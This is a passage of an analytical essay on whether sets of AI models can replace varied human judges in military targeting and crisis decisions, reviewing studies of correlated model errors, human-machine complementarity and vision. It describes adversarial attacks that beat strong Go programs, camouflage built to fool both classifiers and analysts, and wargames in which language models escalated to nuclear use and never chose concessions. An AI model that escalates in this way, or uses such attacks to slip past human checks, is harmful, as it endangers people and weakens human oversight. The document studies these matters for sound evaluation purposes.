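How accurate a weaker judge must be to improve a group's estimate depends on how closely their errors match the others'. Suppose a commander averages the estimates of a good judge and a weaker one, giving both equal weight. If their errors are unrelated, the average is more accurate than the good judge alone as long as the weaker judge's error variance is less than three times the good judge's. If the correlation between their errors is 0.6, the limit falls to about one and a half times. For a majority to improve on individual judgment in yes-or-no votes, each person must usually be right more than half the time. Eleven independent voters who are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority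 92% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 25% of the time. In DASH-3, the best software's plans were viable about twice as often as people's, so averaging or voting with equal weights would have made little sense. People could still have helped by catching the software's few bad plans.

Having judges who tend to make different errors doesn't help if they all rely on the same misleading evidence. Their agreement can then be falsely reassuring, as it was for Ramos in Khowst.

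The way a group combines judgements has to suit the decision. It can average estimates and vote on classifications, but when it is searching for a plan, someone has to be able to recognise the best one. Where a mistake would be irreversible, a force may prefer to let one objection stop the action, and accept that it will sometimes miss a real target. The *Vincennes* had no such procedure. The group did have variety and at least one member with enough skill, because Commander Carlson, on a nearby ship, had correctly judged that the aircraft was not a threat. A standing rule that ships report any disagreement about a possible threat might have brought his judgement to Captain Rogers in time.

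## Whether a varied set of machines could replace varied people

The arithmetic of group error applies to machines as well as people. If an army needs several estimates that go wrong in different ways, it could therefore get them from several models, without human judges.

A drone could carry one model for camera images, another for infrared and a third for radar, each with its own training data and architecture (the internal layout of its network). The models would not tire. Because they are on board, the drone could still check their outputs against one another after jamming cut off the operators who would otherwise switch between them. An army could also test a set of models on thousands of cases before buying it, which it could hardly do with a set of officers.

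Some evidence suggests that groups of models judge well. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models to estimate the probability of events that people were betting on in a play-money market. He used 160 older questions to work out how much weight to give each model, then tested the weights on 94 questions that were settled only after all the models' training had ended. The weighted combination beat every single model and the plain average, but the betting market was still much more accurate than the models. Douven also cites an earlier tournament in which the median of 12 models did about as well as a crowd of 925 human forecasters, though with only 31 questions, the comparison could have missed a real difference.

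### How often models make the same mistake

The largest test of whether models err independently is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong, and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer:

| Source of the questions | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random picks |
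|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models of similar size. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

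However, random picking is a weak baseline. Exam writers make some wrong options tempting, so people who get a question wrong probably also tend to choose the same option. The figures show that the models' errors are not independent, but not that models are more alike than people are.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable. But if 20 models chose vehicles for closer inspection with the same degree of overlap, they would all pass over about a fifth of the vehicles, including any launcher among them.

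Averaging models' answers helps less when their errors are correlated. If the correlation is *r*, even an unlimited number of equally good models is worth no more than 1/*r* independent ones. Several studies have measured this correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared 568 forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used rough numerical estimates, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) looked at models that grade other models' answers.

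| Judges | Correlation of errors | Most they can be worth, in independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Three large models, forecasting | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Different small models, estimating | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Different models, grading answers | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| Members of human crowds | 0.1–0.3 | 3–10 |

The human figures come from earlier research cited in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. The people in that research answered different questions, so the comparison is loose. The graders are about as independent of one another as people are, which suggests that independence depends heavily on the task.

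*Hidden Clones* (2026), the study closest to a drone's work, tested 17 models that answer questions about pictures. As a group, they were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

Asking the same model repeatedly helps even less. In the estimation study, two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so thirty answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) compares this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. Retraining doesn't help much either. Two graders that differed only in the random seed used in training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average for different models.

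Buying from different developers may not solve the problem. In *Hidden Clones*, models from different families had less similar errors (0.53) than models from the same family (0.67), but the estimation study found no clear difference. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from another family shared as many errors as one from the same family. Pairing a model that tended not to commit to an answer with one that usually did was more helpful. The pair with the least similar errors gained 10 points, compared with 3 for the pair with the most similar errors. The study tested only six pairings, so this is only a hint that an army should compare its models' errors instead of counting suppliers.

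Even when models differ, somebody has to know which one to believe. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models multiple-choice questions. The best model answered 90.5% correctly and the worst 57.7%. If the best model voted with two as weak as the worst, the majority would be right about 77% of the time, even if their errors were independent. An army would then do better to use the best model alone, provided it knew which one that was.

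In all these tests, the models worked from the same text or pictures. Models with different sensors would have different evidence, so their errors might be much less alike. Using different sensors is the most promising kind of machine variety for an army, but these tests did not examine it.

### A weakness that strong Go programs shared

The best programs for the board game Go have long been far stronger than any person. Yet researchers trained an attacking program that beat KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, in 97% of games. Amateurs could beat the attacker, but it had learned to create a kind of position that KataGo misjudged. People could understand the strategy and win with it themselves. It also worked against several other leading programs (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*).

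Tseng and colleagues examined three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to add examples of the attack to KataGo's training. The second was nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, and the third was a new program with a different architecture. Training against the attack worked well against the versions used in training. But new attackers won in new ways, in one case with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender.

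The program with the new architecture had the same weakness, though an army would probably have counted it as a different model. The researchers suspect the training method, because all these programs learned by playing against themselves. A force that buys three architectures but trains them all in one simulator could likewise give them all the same weakness.

Newer programs may have lost this weakness, but the episode shows that several programs with very high average skill can share a blind spot that an ordinary player can see. This is a good reason to have a person look at the board, but a weaker reason to have varied people, since almost any amateur could do this.

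### Crisis games with people and models

Crisis games can show how much players' choices differ but not whose errors are independent, because nobody can mark a decision in an imaginary crisis right or wrong. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made the most direct early comparison of people and language models in *Human vs. Machine*. In their game, 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds played in 48 teams, each advising the US president while small Chinese militia vessels surrounded an American carrier group near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for using force, including a new AI weapon, and then had to respond after the weapon accidentally caused Chinese casualties. The researchers also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o play the game by writing out the discussion of an imaginary team.

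GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. This was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. In the first move, all three models chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon pick out targets.

The paper gives no direct figure for the spread of decisions, but two of its results bear on it. Among teams that first tried to calm the crisis, 65% of human teams turned aggressive after the accident, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. The human teams were therefore more divided, although there were so few of them that the margins of error are wide. The imaginary teams also behaved much the same whether the researchers described the players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. These imaginary players seldom disagreed, and Lamparth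 and colleagues call their discussions a "farcical harmony".

These models are now old. The experiment also had one model imagine a whole team, so it tested whether a single model can imitate varied people. A panel of different models might do better.

Later games suggest that different models do have different styles. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games. Claude escalated steadily but never started an all-out nuclear war. Gemini was erratic. GPT-5.2 held back and won none of its open-ended games against the other two, but in games with a deadline it escalated sharply and won 75%.

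Despite these differences, none of the three models ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side, and tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. A president who consulted all three would have heard advice in different styles, but none of it would have proposed a concession.

That similarity may come from the game. In a few runs, League and Dawson let AI players set their own aims, and the players found ways out of the crisis. When the instructions told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were used. Players could also write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, as in Payne's game, so League and Dawson can't tell which difference from Payne's game mattered. People given the same menu and goals might have escalated too, but Payne's tournament had no human players.

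*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on 151 scenarios, using about 380,000 answers. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 differed significantly on how far to escalate a crisis. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% to 23% across the models. No pair differed on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, and nearly every answer was no. GLM and DeepSeek were the most similar pair on escalation but not on arms control. An army would therefore have to check how much its models differ separately for each kind of decision.

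The same study weakens one of the main arguments for machine leadership, that software would give the same answer on every shift. Each model answered each question five times, with the options in a different order each time. On questions about escalation, all five answers matched only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An army could reduce the randomness in a model's settings, but the model would then repeat one of those answers whether or not it was right.

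### Officers who learn to think alike

Armies work hard to reduce the human variety that comparisons like these tend to take for granted. Doctrine and common training exist partly so that a commander can predict what the neighbouring unit will do. Promotion may favour officers who think like those already in charge. Rank can also hide the differences that remain. If a colonel speaks first and five captains agree, the captains may be deferring to the colonel instead of giving their own opinions.

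People can be alike even when no army has made them so. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing limited forces between battlefields. In their version, each player spread 100 campaign trips over nine states and won a state by sending more trips there than the opponent. The final tournament had 207 entries from people and 207 from 26 language models, and people took all ten top places.

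The models' numbers clustered more, with 43% of their allocations ending in the digit 1, compared with about 19% of people's. But people's broad plans were more alike. Nearly half of the people concentrated on five of the nine states, compared with fewer than a fifth of the models' entries. The common human plan was a good one, so the similarity didn't hurt them here, but an opponent who knew about it in advance could have prepared for it. The players were volunteers, nearly half of them students, and officers with the same schooling might be even more alike.

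Evidence also suggests that military training leaves a good deal of variety. The officers who judged how many civilian deaths a strike could justify had all learned the same principle but still disagreed on the numbers. Those were disagreements about values, though, and officers may be much more alike in what they fail to notice. Several trained observers in the Khowst platoon all misread the same scene.

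This affects how far we can rely on the human figures, because the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 describe members of civilian crowds. If officers from one service had a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of them would be worth no more than two independent judges, hardly better than the small language models. Lieutenant Colonel Petrov attributed his doubts about the Soviet alarm to a civilian education that his colleagues lacked. An army that wants variety from its people may have to recruit for it deliberately and avoid training that removes it.

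### A test that could decide the matter

Existing studies each provide part of the answer. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which NATO defence attachés faced an AI-run opponent in an Arctic crisis, but a contest between people and a machine does not show whether the two would make the same mistakes. Jensen and colleagues want experts to answer their scenarios too, which would allow the spread of human and machine answers to be compared. League and Dawson propose running a single game a few hundred times to find out whether escalation comes from the model or from the goals.

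To settle whether machines can replace varied people, researchers would need cases with known answers, such as pictures of real vehicles and decoys. Four groups would judge them: officers with the same training, officers with deliberately different backgrounds, repeated runs of one model, and current models that differ in design, training data and sensors. Each person should answer alone before any discussion, so that junior officers don't hide their disagreement with senior ones. Some cases should be ordinary and some unlike anything in training. A team playing the enemy should build the rest after studying each group's habits, because the first view is a claim about robustness against an enemy.

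The researchers would then calculate how closely errors match within each group and, most importantly, between people and models. Suppose a force already averages the estimates of a large number of models, each with an error variance of 1, and any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.6. The average has an error variance of 0.60, and more models of the same kind will not lower it. Adding one equally accurate person, whose errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with each model's, and giving that person half the weight lowers the variance to 0.50.

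If the person's error variance is twice a model's, weighting them equally raises the figure to 0.79, which is worse than leaving the person out. Giving the person about a sixth of the weight instead lowers it to 0.55. If the person's errors are as correlated with the models' errors as the models' errors are with one another, an equally accurate person adds no more than another model would.

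## How human and machine perception differ and how to study the difference

A person adds little to a set of models unless the person and the models make mistakes on different cases. Researchers have studied this closely in vision, where they can show the same pictures to people and to image classifiers (programs that name the object in a picture). The pictures mostly show everyday objects such as cats, chairs and trucks, so the results suggest what differences to look for in military images but not how large they would be.

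### Why people and classifiers fail on different pictures

People and classifiers rely on different cues. Researchers test this by giving one object's outline the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) report that, among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 96% of people's answers followed the shape, compared with 60% for OpenCLIP, a strong open model. Blurring the pictures raised the model's figure to 96% without retraining.

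The likely reason is that people in these tests see each picture for only a fifth of a second. In that time, the eye and the early stages of vision pass on little fine detail, while the model receives every pixel. A pattern painted on a truck might therefore fool a model, while an analyst who glances at the screen still recognizes the truck by its outline. An analyst with time to zoom in may respond more like the model.

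Distorting a picture used to reduce models' accuracy much more than people's. Models are now trained on web pictures that include plenty of blur and noise, so *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six distortions that were probably not in the models' training data. One covers the object with stickers, and another rebuilds the picture from bent vertical lines. Nineteen people made 11,400 judgements, with 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. The best model and the best person did about equally well on three of the distortions, and the model did far better on the other three. People still did better than every model on the strongest version of the vertical-line distortion.

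This weakens a common assumption behind human-machine teaming, that people hold up better than software when conditions change. But Li and colleagues chose their six distortions in advance, whereas an enemy would keep looking for one that worked.

People's advantage over machines at recognising objects from unusual viewpoints depends on how long they can look. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people recognised 69.8% of the objects after a 40-millisecond glimpse, 88.4% after 150 milliseconds and 98.9% with unlimited time. Even after the shortest glimpse, their errors differed from the networks' errors, because people relied more on an object's structure and the networks more on its details. According to *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), people take longer the further an object is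 from upright, while a standard network spends the same time on every picture. Networks are hard to improve with more training data, because it is difficult to collect enough photographs of objects in odd positions. An analyst with a minute to look may therefore recognise an overturned launcher that software misses, but a crew with a fraction of a second loses much of that advantage.

Camouflage can defeat both people and machines. *Look Where Camouflage Breaks* (2026) shows two failures of a recent detector. In one picture, it marked a striped object with strong colour contrast instead of the target. In another, it could not separate a ghost pipefish from the rock beside it, which had the same texture. Some camouflage researchers use a standard detector's confidence as a cheap substitute for human observers, which makes sense only if many of the same scenes are hard for both.

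An analyst also has to understand how the things in a scene relate to one another. Older programs often recognised an important object but left it out of their descriptions. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) finds few such errors in newer models that handle both text and images, although one, Gemini, mistook a lamp for a second gun.

Models did much worse than people at judging where someone is looking. In *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025), people asked which of two objects someone was looking at were right 94% of the time. GPT-5.2 was right 64% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With four objects, people scored 76% and GPT-5.2 scored 31%. Newer models may have caught up, but an army should check before it relies on one to tell whether someone beside a road is watching a patrol.

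### Measuring whether two judges make the same mistakes

Accuracy alone cannot show whether two judges fail on the same pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore introduced a measure called error consistency:

*k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)*

Two judges agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated. A *k* of 0 means they agree no more often than chance predicts, and a *k* of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures.

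Suppose an analyst and a program judge 1,000 images. The analyst gets 80% right, the program gets 90% right, and both get the same 30 wrong. The analyst therefore misses 170 images that the program gets right, the program misses 70 that the analyst gets right, and both are right on 730. They agree on 760 images, so observed agreement is 0.76. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. This gives *k* = (0.76 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or about 0.08.

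If the team always knew which of the two to believe, it would get 97% right, because only the 30 shared misses would remain. If it chose between them at random, it would get 85%, which is worse than the program alone. The table shows how the result changes with the number of shared misses:

| Images both miss | Observed agreement | *k* | Accuracy with perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | −0.15 | 100% |
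| 20 | 0.74 | 0 | 98% |
| 30 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 97% |
| 60 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 94% |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 90% |

In the last row, the analyst catches none of the program's mistakes, yet *k* is only 0.62 because the analyst also makes 100 mistakes that the program doesn't. A *k* well below 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that a person will catch any of the program's mistakes. For this reason, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, recommend comparing judges of similar accuracy. When two judges are equally accurate, *k* equals the ordinary correlation between their errors.

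Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflicted. *k* averaged 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between a person and a standard network called ResNet-50, and it was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and a network designed to imitate the brain. The two networks' errors were therefore far more alike than two people's, while people's and machines' errors had very little in common. For a team that wants independent errors, these results favour mixing people with machines over adding more machines of the same kind.

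### Which differences have narrowed

Models have caught up with people in accuracy much faster than they have come to make the same mistakes. On the six new distortions, Li and colleagues found values of *k* between 0 and 0.4 for people and models, about the same range as earlier work found with older models.

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, asked 45 models to name objects from their silhouettes alone. Thirty-four were more accurate than people, but only four of these also matched people's errors as closely as people match one another's. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest. The test had only 80 pictures, so the number of human-like models is uncertain. Geirhos and colleagues had also already seen the difference between people and models shrink on silhouettes in 2020.

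*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) found that no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with one another. The study used different models and pictures, including many distorted photographs, and ranked the distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy. The ranking matters because easy pictures produce too few mistakes to compare, while unrecognisable ones make people guess, so they no longer make the same mistakes as one another.

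Wolff and colleagues found that blurring the pictures also brought OpenCLIP's errors closer to people's, raising *k* from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people. But it cut the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%. Blurring is useful for building a model of human vision but bad for a team, because the machine becomes less accurate and its mistakes overlap more with its partner's. An army that wants machines to cover for people should therefore not make human-like perception a goal for them.

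### Combining two judgements of one picture

To benefit from different errors, a team has to decide whom to believe about each picture. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues used each judge's confidence to do this in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022). They added noise at four levels to 1,200 photographs of objects in 16 categories, producing 4,800 pictures. Then 145 people named the objects and rated their confidence as low, medium or high, giving at least six answers per picture.

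Five classifiers judged the same pictures and gave a probability for each of the 16 categories. The researchers retrained the classifiers by different amounts on noisy pictures, so that some performed worse than people and others better.

Their method assumes that each judge, human or machine, has a hidden score for every category and that the right category tends to score higher. A classifier's probabilities reveal its scores almost directly, while a person's choice and confidence rating give only a rough indication of theirs. From pictures with known answers, the method estimates how well each kind of judge separates right categories from wrong ones, how informative a confidence rating is, and how closely the judges' scores are correlated. It then calculates the most probable category for a new picture from both judges' answers. For example, if a person hesitantly answers "boat" and a classifier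 confidently answers "truck", the method may choose "truck".

The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. On the noisiest pictures, the combined answer was right 74.8% of the time. Removing the classifier's confidence lowered this to 70.1%, while removing the person's confidence lowered it to 73.8%. Removing both, along with the correction for each judge's habitual mistakes, lowered it to 63.6%.

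Steyvers and colleagues set a harder test than beating each partner alone: a mixed pair had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. Whether it does depends on the partners' abilities and on how closely their scores match. Let *h* and *m* measure how well the person and the machine separate the right category from the wrong ones, and let *r* be the correlation between their scores. If the scores are equally noisy, the strength of the pair is

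*(h² + m² − 2rhm) / (1 − r²)*

and greater strength means greater accuracy. Set *m* to 1, so that the machine alone has a strength of 1. Two such machines with a correlation of 0.71, one of the values in the study, have a strength of 1.17. The corresponding figure for a person and a machine was 0.33. At that correlation, a person with an *h* of 0.8 brings the mixed pair to 1.25, which beats two machines. A person with an *h* of 0.6 brings it to only 1.08, so a second machine would be a better addition.

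The break-even point is an *h* of about 0.72. It would fall to about 0.41 if the person's scores were unrelated to the machine's, and rise to 1 if they were as closely related as two machines' scores. A weaker partner can therefore help, but only within what Steyvers and colleagues call a relatively narrow band. The old classifier AlexNet was sometimes too weak, and pairing a person with it then worked no better than pairing two people.

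Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replaced this method with a simpler weighted vote. When there are two possible answers, each judge's vote is +1 or −1, multiplied by the judge's confidence and by a weight learned from past cases. The sign of the total decides the answer. On one set of questions, the weighted vote took seconds, while the earlier method would have taken 12 to 13 days.

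On the noisiest pictures, adding a person to one or two classifiers always improved accuracy. It made no difference whether the vote used confidence, so most of the benefit probably came from having different judges. In a second task, 171 neuroscientists and three language models tried to tell the real summary of a study from an altered one. The models were more accurate than the experts, but adding a human judgement still improved every team, though not reliably if the vote ignored confidence. Yáñez and colleagues deliberately chose models that were not too far ahead of people, and those models are now old. They acknowledge that a model that is never wrong would not need teammates.

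Often an operator has time to give only an answer, with no confidence rating. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, handle this by using the person's record. Suppose software gives a 70% chance that a truck carries a launcher, and that such estimates have proved reliable. The analyst says there is no launcher. In the past, this analyst has said so for 20% of trucks with launchers and 90% of trucks without. The combined probability of a launcher is

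*(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.34*

The calculation assumes that, among images with the same correct label, the person's judgement and the classifier's are unrelated. On one set of ordinary photographs, people alone were wrong 4.62% of the time, the classifier 6.10% and the combination 2.85%. As few as ten labelled pictures were enough to fit the method, so an army could adjust it quickly for a new operator. The adjustment may work poorly, though, if the terrain has changed since the pictures were taken.

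In all three studies, people judged the cases without seeing the machine's answer, and a formula then combined their judgments with the machine's. Many military systems instead give the machine's advice to a person who then decides, and these experiments did not test whether that person would weigh it as well as the formula does.

### Reading a judgement from brain signals

Military researchers have tried to read a person's judgement from brain activity instead of waiting for an answer. They show the person several pictures per second while a cap of electrodes records the brain's activity. When a picture contains something the person is looking for, the brain tends to produce a recognisable signal about a third of a second later.

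DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, used this signal in its Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System. A wide-angle camera and software picked out possible threats, and a person wearing the cap viewed them in quick succession. DARPA announced in 2012 that the camera and software alone had produced 810 false alarms an hour in tests. With the person included, the system produced five an hour and recognised 91% of targets.

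That reduction is impressive, but the comparison does not show how much the brain signal contributed to it. A person pressing a button might also have rejected most of the false alarms, though probably more slowly. A modern detector would probably leave fewer false alarms to remove than this software did. The person also saw only what the software had selected, so they could not find targets it had missed.

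Behavioural experiments support the idea that a brief glance can be enough to find a target. In *Expert camouflage-breakers can accurately localize search targets*, Branch, Lewis and colleagues (2021) tested people trained to tell whether a computer-generated scene contained a camouflaged target. They could also locate the target after seeing the scene for 50 milliseconds, without having been trained to do so. The study had only six volunteers, and the scenes showed things like foliage and fruit. In Jagwire's *Camouflage breakers can find a target in less than a second*, a programme manager at the Army Research Laboratory saw an opportunity to extend the training to real searches.

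### A study with military images

These experiments do not show whether people catch what current models miss in military pictures, or whether different people catch different things. The test outlined earlier, in which analysts and models judge the same pictures of vehicles and decoys, could answer both questions. Half the pictures might contain a vehicle and half only a decoy or empty ground. Researchers should report missed vehicles and false alarms separately, because both count as errors in *k*.

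The images need to be hard enough to produce mistakes. Klein and colleagues suggest aiming for about 75% accuracy, and no more than 90%, with at least 1,000 trials per judge. In their simulations, even 400 trials left *k* uncertain over a range of about 0.2, roughly as large as the difference between people and machines in an influential earlier study. An established military method could help set the difficulty. NSRDEC's *Photosimulation camouflage detection test* (2009) describes how a US Army laboratory used computer simulations to find the distance at which people have a 50% chance of detecting each camouflage pattern.

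Each analyst should see every image, in a different random order so that tiredness late in a session is not mistaken for a difficulty they share. Part of the test should limit viewing to a second or less and part should allow unlimited time, because viewing time made a large difference with unusual viewpoints.

Analysts should also judge some images twice, several weeks apart, to separate lasting differences in what they notice from momentary lapses. Suppose an analyst judges the same 1,000 images in both sessions and misses 200 each time. The analyst would miss about 40 images both times if every miss were a random lapse, and all 200 if every miss came from a lasting difference. If the number is 120, *k* between the two sessions is 0.5. An analyst whose own judgments agree only that well is unlikely to agree closely with another person or a model, so a low *k* between an analyst and a model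 could come largely from lapses.

If a lasting weakness causes the errors, a commander should send that kind of image to a different person or machine, but a lapse can happen on any image, so the remedy is a second look. People get better at finding camouflaged targets with practice, which complicates the second session. *Defeating Crypsis* (Troscianko, Lown and colleagues, 2013) studied this learning over repeated trials. Researchers should therefore withhold the answers between sessions and include new images of the same difficulty to measure any general improvement.

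Studies should test new terrain as a separate condition. *Optimizing colour for camouflage and visibility using deep learning* (Fennell, Talas and colleagues, 2019) tested targets in temperate forest and semi-arid desert and accounted for differences in observers' colour vision. A military study could train the models and the rule for combining judgements on forest images, then test them on desert images. If a model is reliable in the forest, the rule may give it too much weight in the desert.

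Tests also need images designed to deceive. Patterns designed to fool a classifier are often conspicuous to people, but *Unnoticed Yet Effective*, by Xie, Ruan and colleagues, presents camouflage meant to fool both. The review *Evaluation techniques for modern military camouflage* calls for tests that address human and AI detection alike. The team playing the enemy should therefore make some images to fool the models, some to fool the analysts and some to fool both. If analysts help only with the images aimed at the models, an enemy who knows that people are checking can remove most of the benefit of having them.

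Each analyst would make 4,000 judgements: 1,000 each for images of familiar terrain, new terrain and deception, plus 1,000 repeats. At ten seconds each, this would take about 11 hours, which is feasible over several days.

Analysts should record an answer and a confidence rating before they see any advice from a model. *Experimental Evaluation of Camouflage Effectiveness* warns that when a display highlights some objects too strongly, observers may overlook the rest of the scene. Once an analyst has seen a box around a truck, researchers can't learn whether the analyst would have noticed a launcher behind it without the box. After the first answer is recorded, researchers could show the advice and ask again to see how often it corrects a mistake and how often it causes one.

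The results would also show whether an army needs people who differ from one another or whether any competent person will do. Suppose all the models miss the same 100 vehicles and each analyst finds 40 of them. If every analyst finds the same 40, three analysts find no more than one does. If each analyst's detections are statistically independent of the others', three analysts find about 78 between them. In that case, differences between people are worth having as long as the extra false alarms are tolerable.

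## Whether a person and a machine together beat the better of the two

An analyst who finds vehicles that the models miss helps a force only if the team's final answer reflects what the analyst found. Researchers call it augmentation when a person with a machine does better than a person alone, and complementarity when the pair also does better than the machine alone. The published results of the Air Force's DASH experiments do not include the comparison with the machine alone.

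### What the pooled experiments show

The largest collection of such comparisons is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, which used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, from 1,955 comparisons). But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35).

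The number *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. If analysts working alone average 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of 0.53 means that analysts with AI average about 75. A *g* of −0.35 means that a team averages 3.5 points below its better partner. Researchers can use *g* to pool results from tests of speed, accuracy and quality, but a gain of the same size may matter much more in one task than in another.

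The −0.35 estimate comes from only 54 experiments, whose results varied widely, and it shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. The comparison also uses whichever partner scored better, whereas an army has to choose before seeing the scores. Choosing afterwards slightly favours the better partner because some of its lead may be luck.

The same researchers had already found a similar loss with older kinds of AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments and found that a person and an AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The two reviews share almost no studies.

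In the 2024 review, the result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people were better, the combination beat both partners (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers found both patterns using the same screen layout and equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
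| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the machine. If so, as models improve, a person advised by a machine will less often do better than either would alone, because people will outperform machines at fewer tasks.

However, in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision, so the review is mainly evidence about AI advice. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task, too few to show a reliable gain. The 2026 review also found better results where people and AI divided the work, but it tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, so this finding still needs to be confirmed.

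### Room for improvement that teams did not use

Two experiments from 2026 tried other ways of combining people with language models. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,886 questions on things like specialist knowledge, long documents and deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online answered them separately. A rule then chose between the AI's answer and the people's majority answer, depending on how confident each was. On 952 test questions, the people were right 49.9% of the time, the AI 68.9% and the combination 69.3%. The study was far too small to distinguish a gain of 0.4 points from chance.

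The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule could have added only about nine points. The actual rule captured very little of that because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet on some of those questions, people caught manipulation and the signs of everyday fraud, while the AI caught technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations.

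In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) chose tasks on which models were right less than 70% of the time, which left more for people to correct. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, ranging from fact-checking to reviewing an AI agent's plans for unsafe steps. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time, and the model Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. People were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions, so someone who always picked the better of the two answers would have been right 78.0% of the time.

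People also complemented a model better than a second model did. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two models, Sonnet and Google's Gemini. This is good evidence for adding people to a set of models even when the people are slightly less accurate.

The difficulty was again choosing between the answers. Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups. Even when they picked the best rule for each after seeing the test results, their average score was 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

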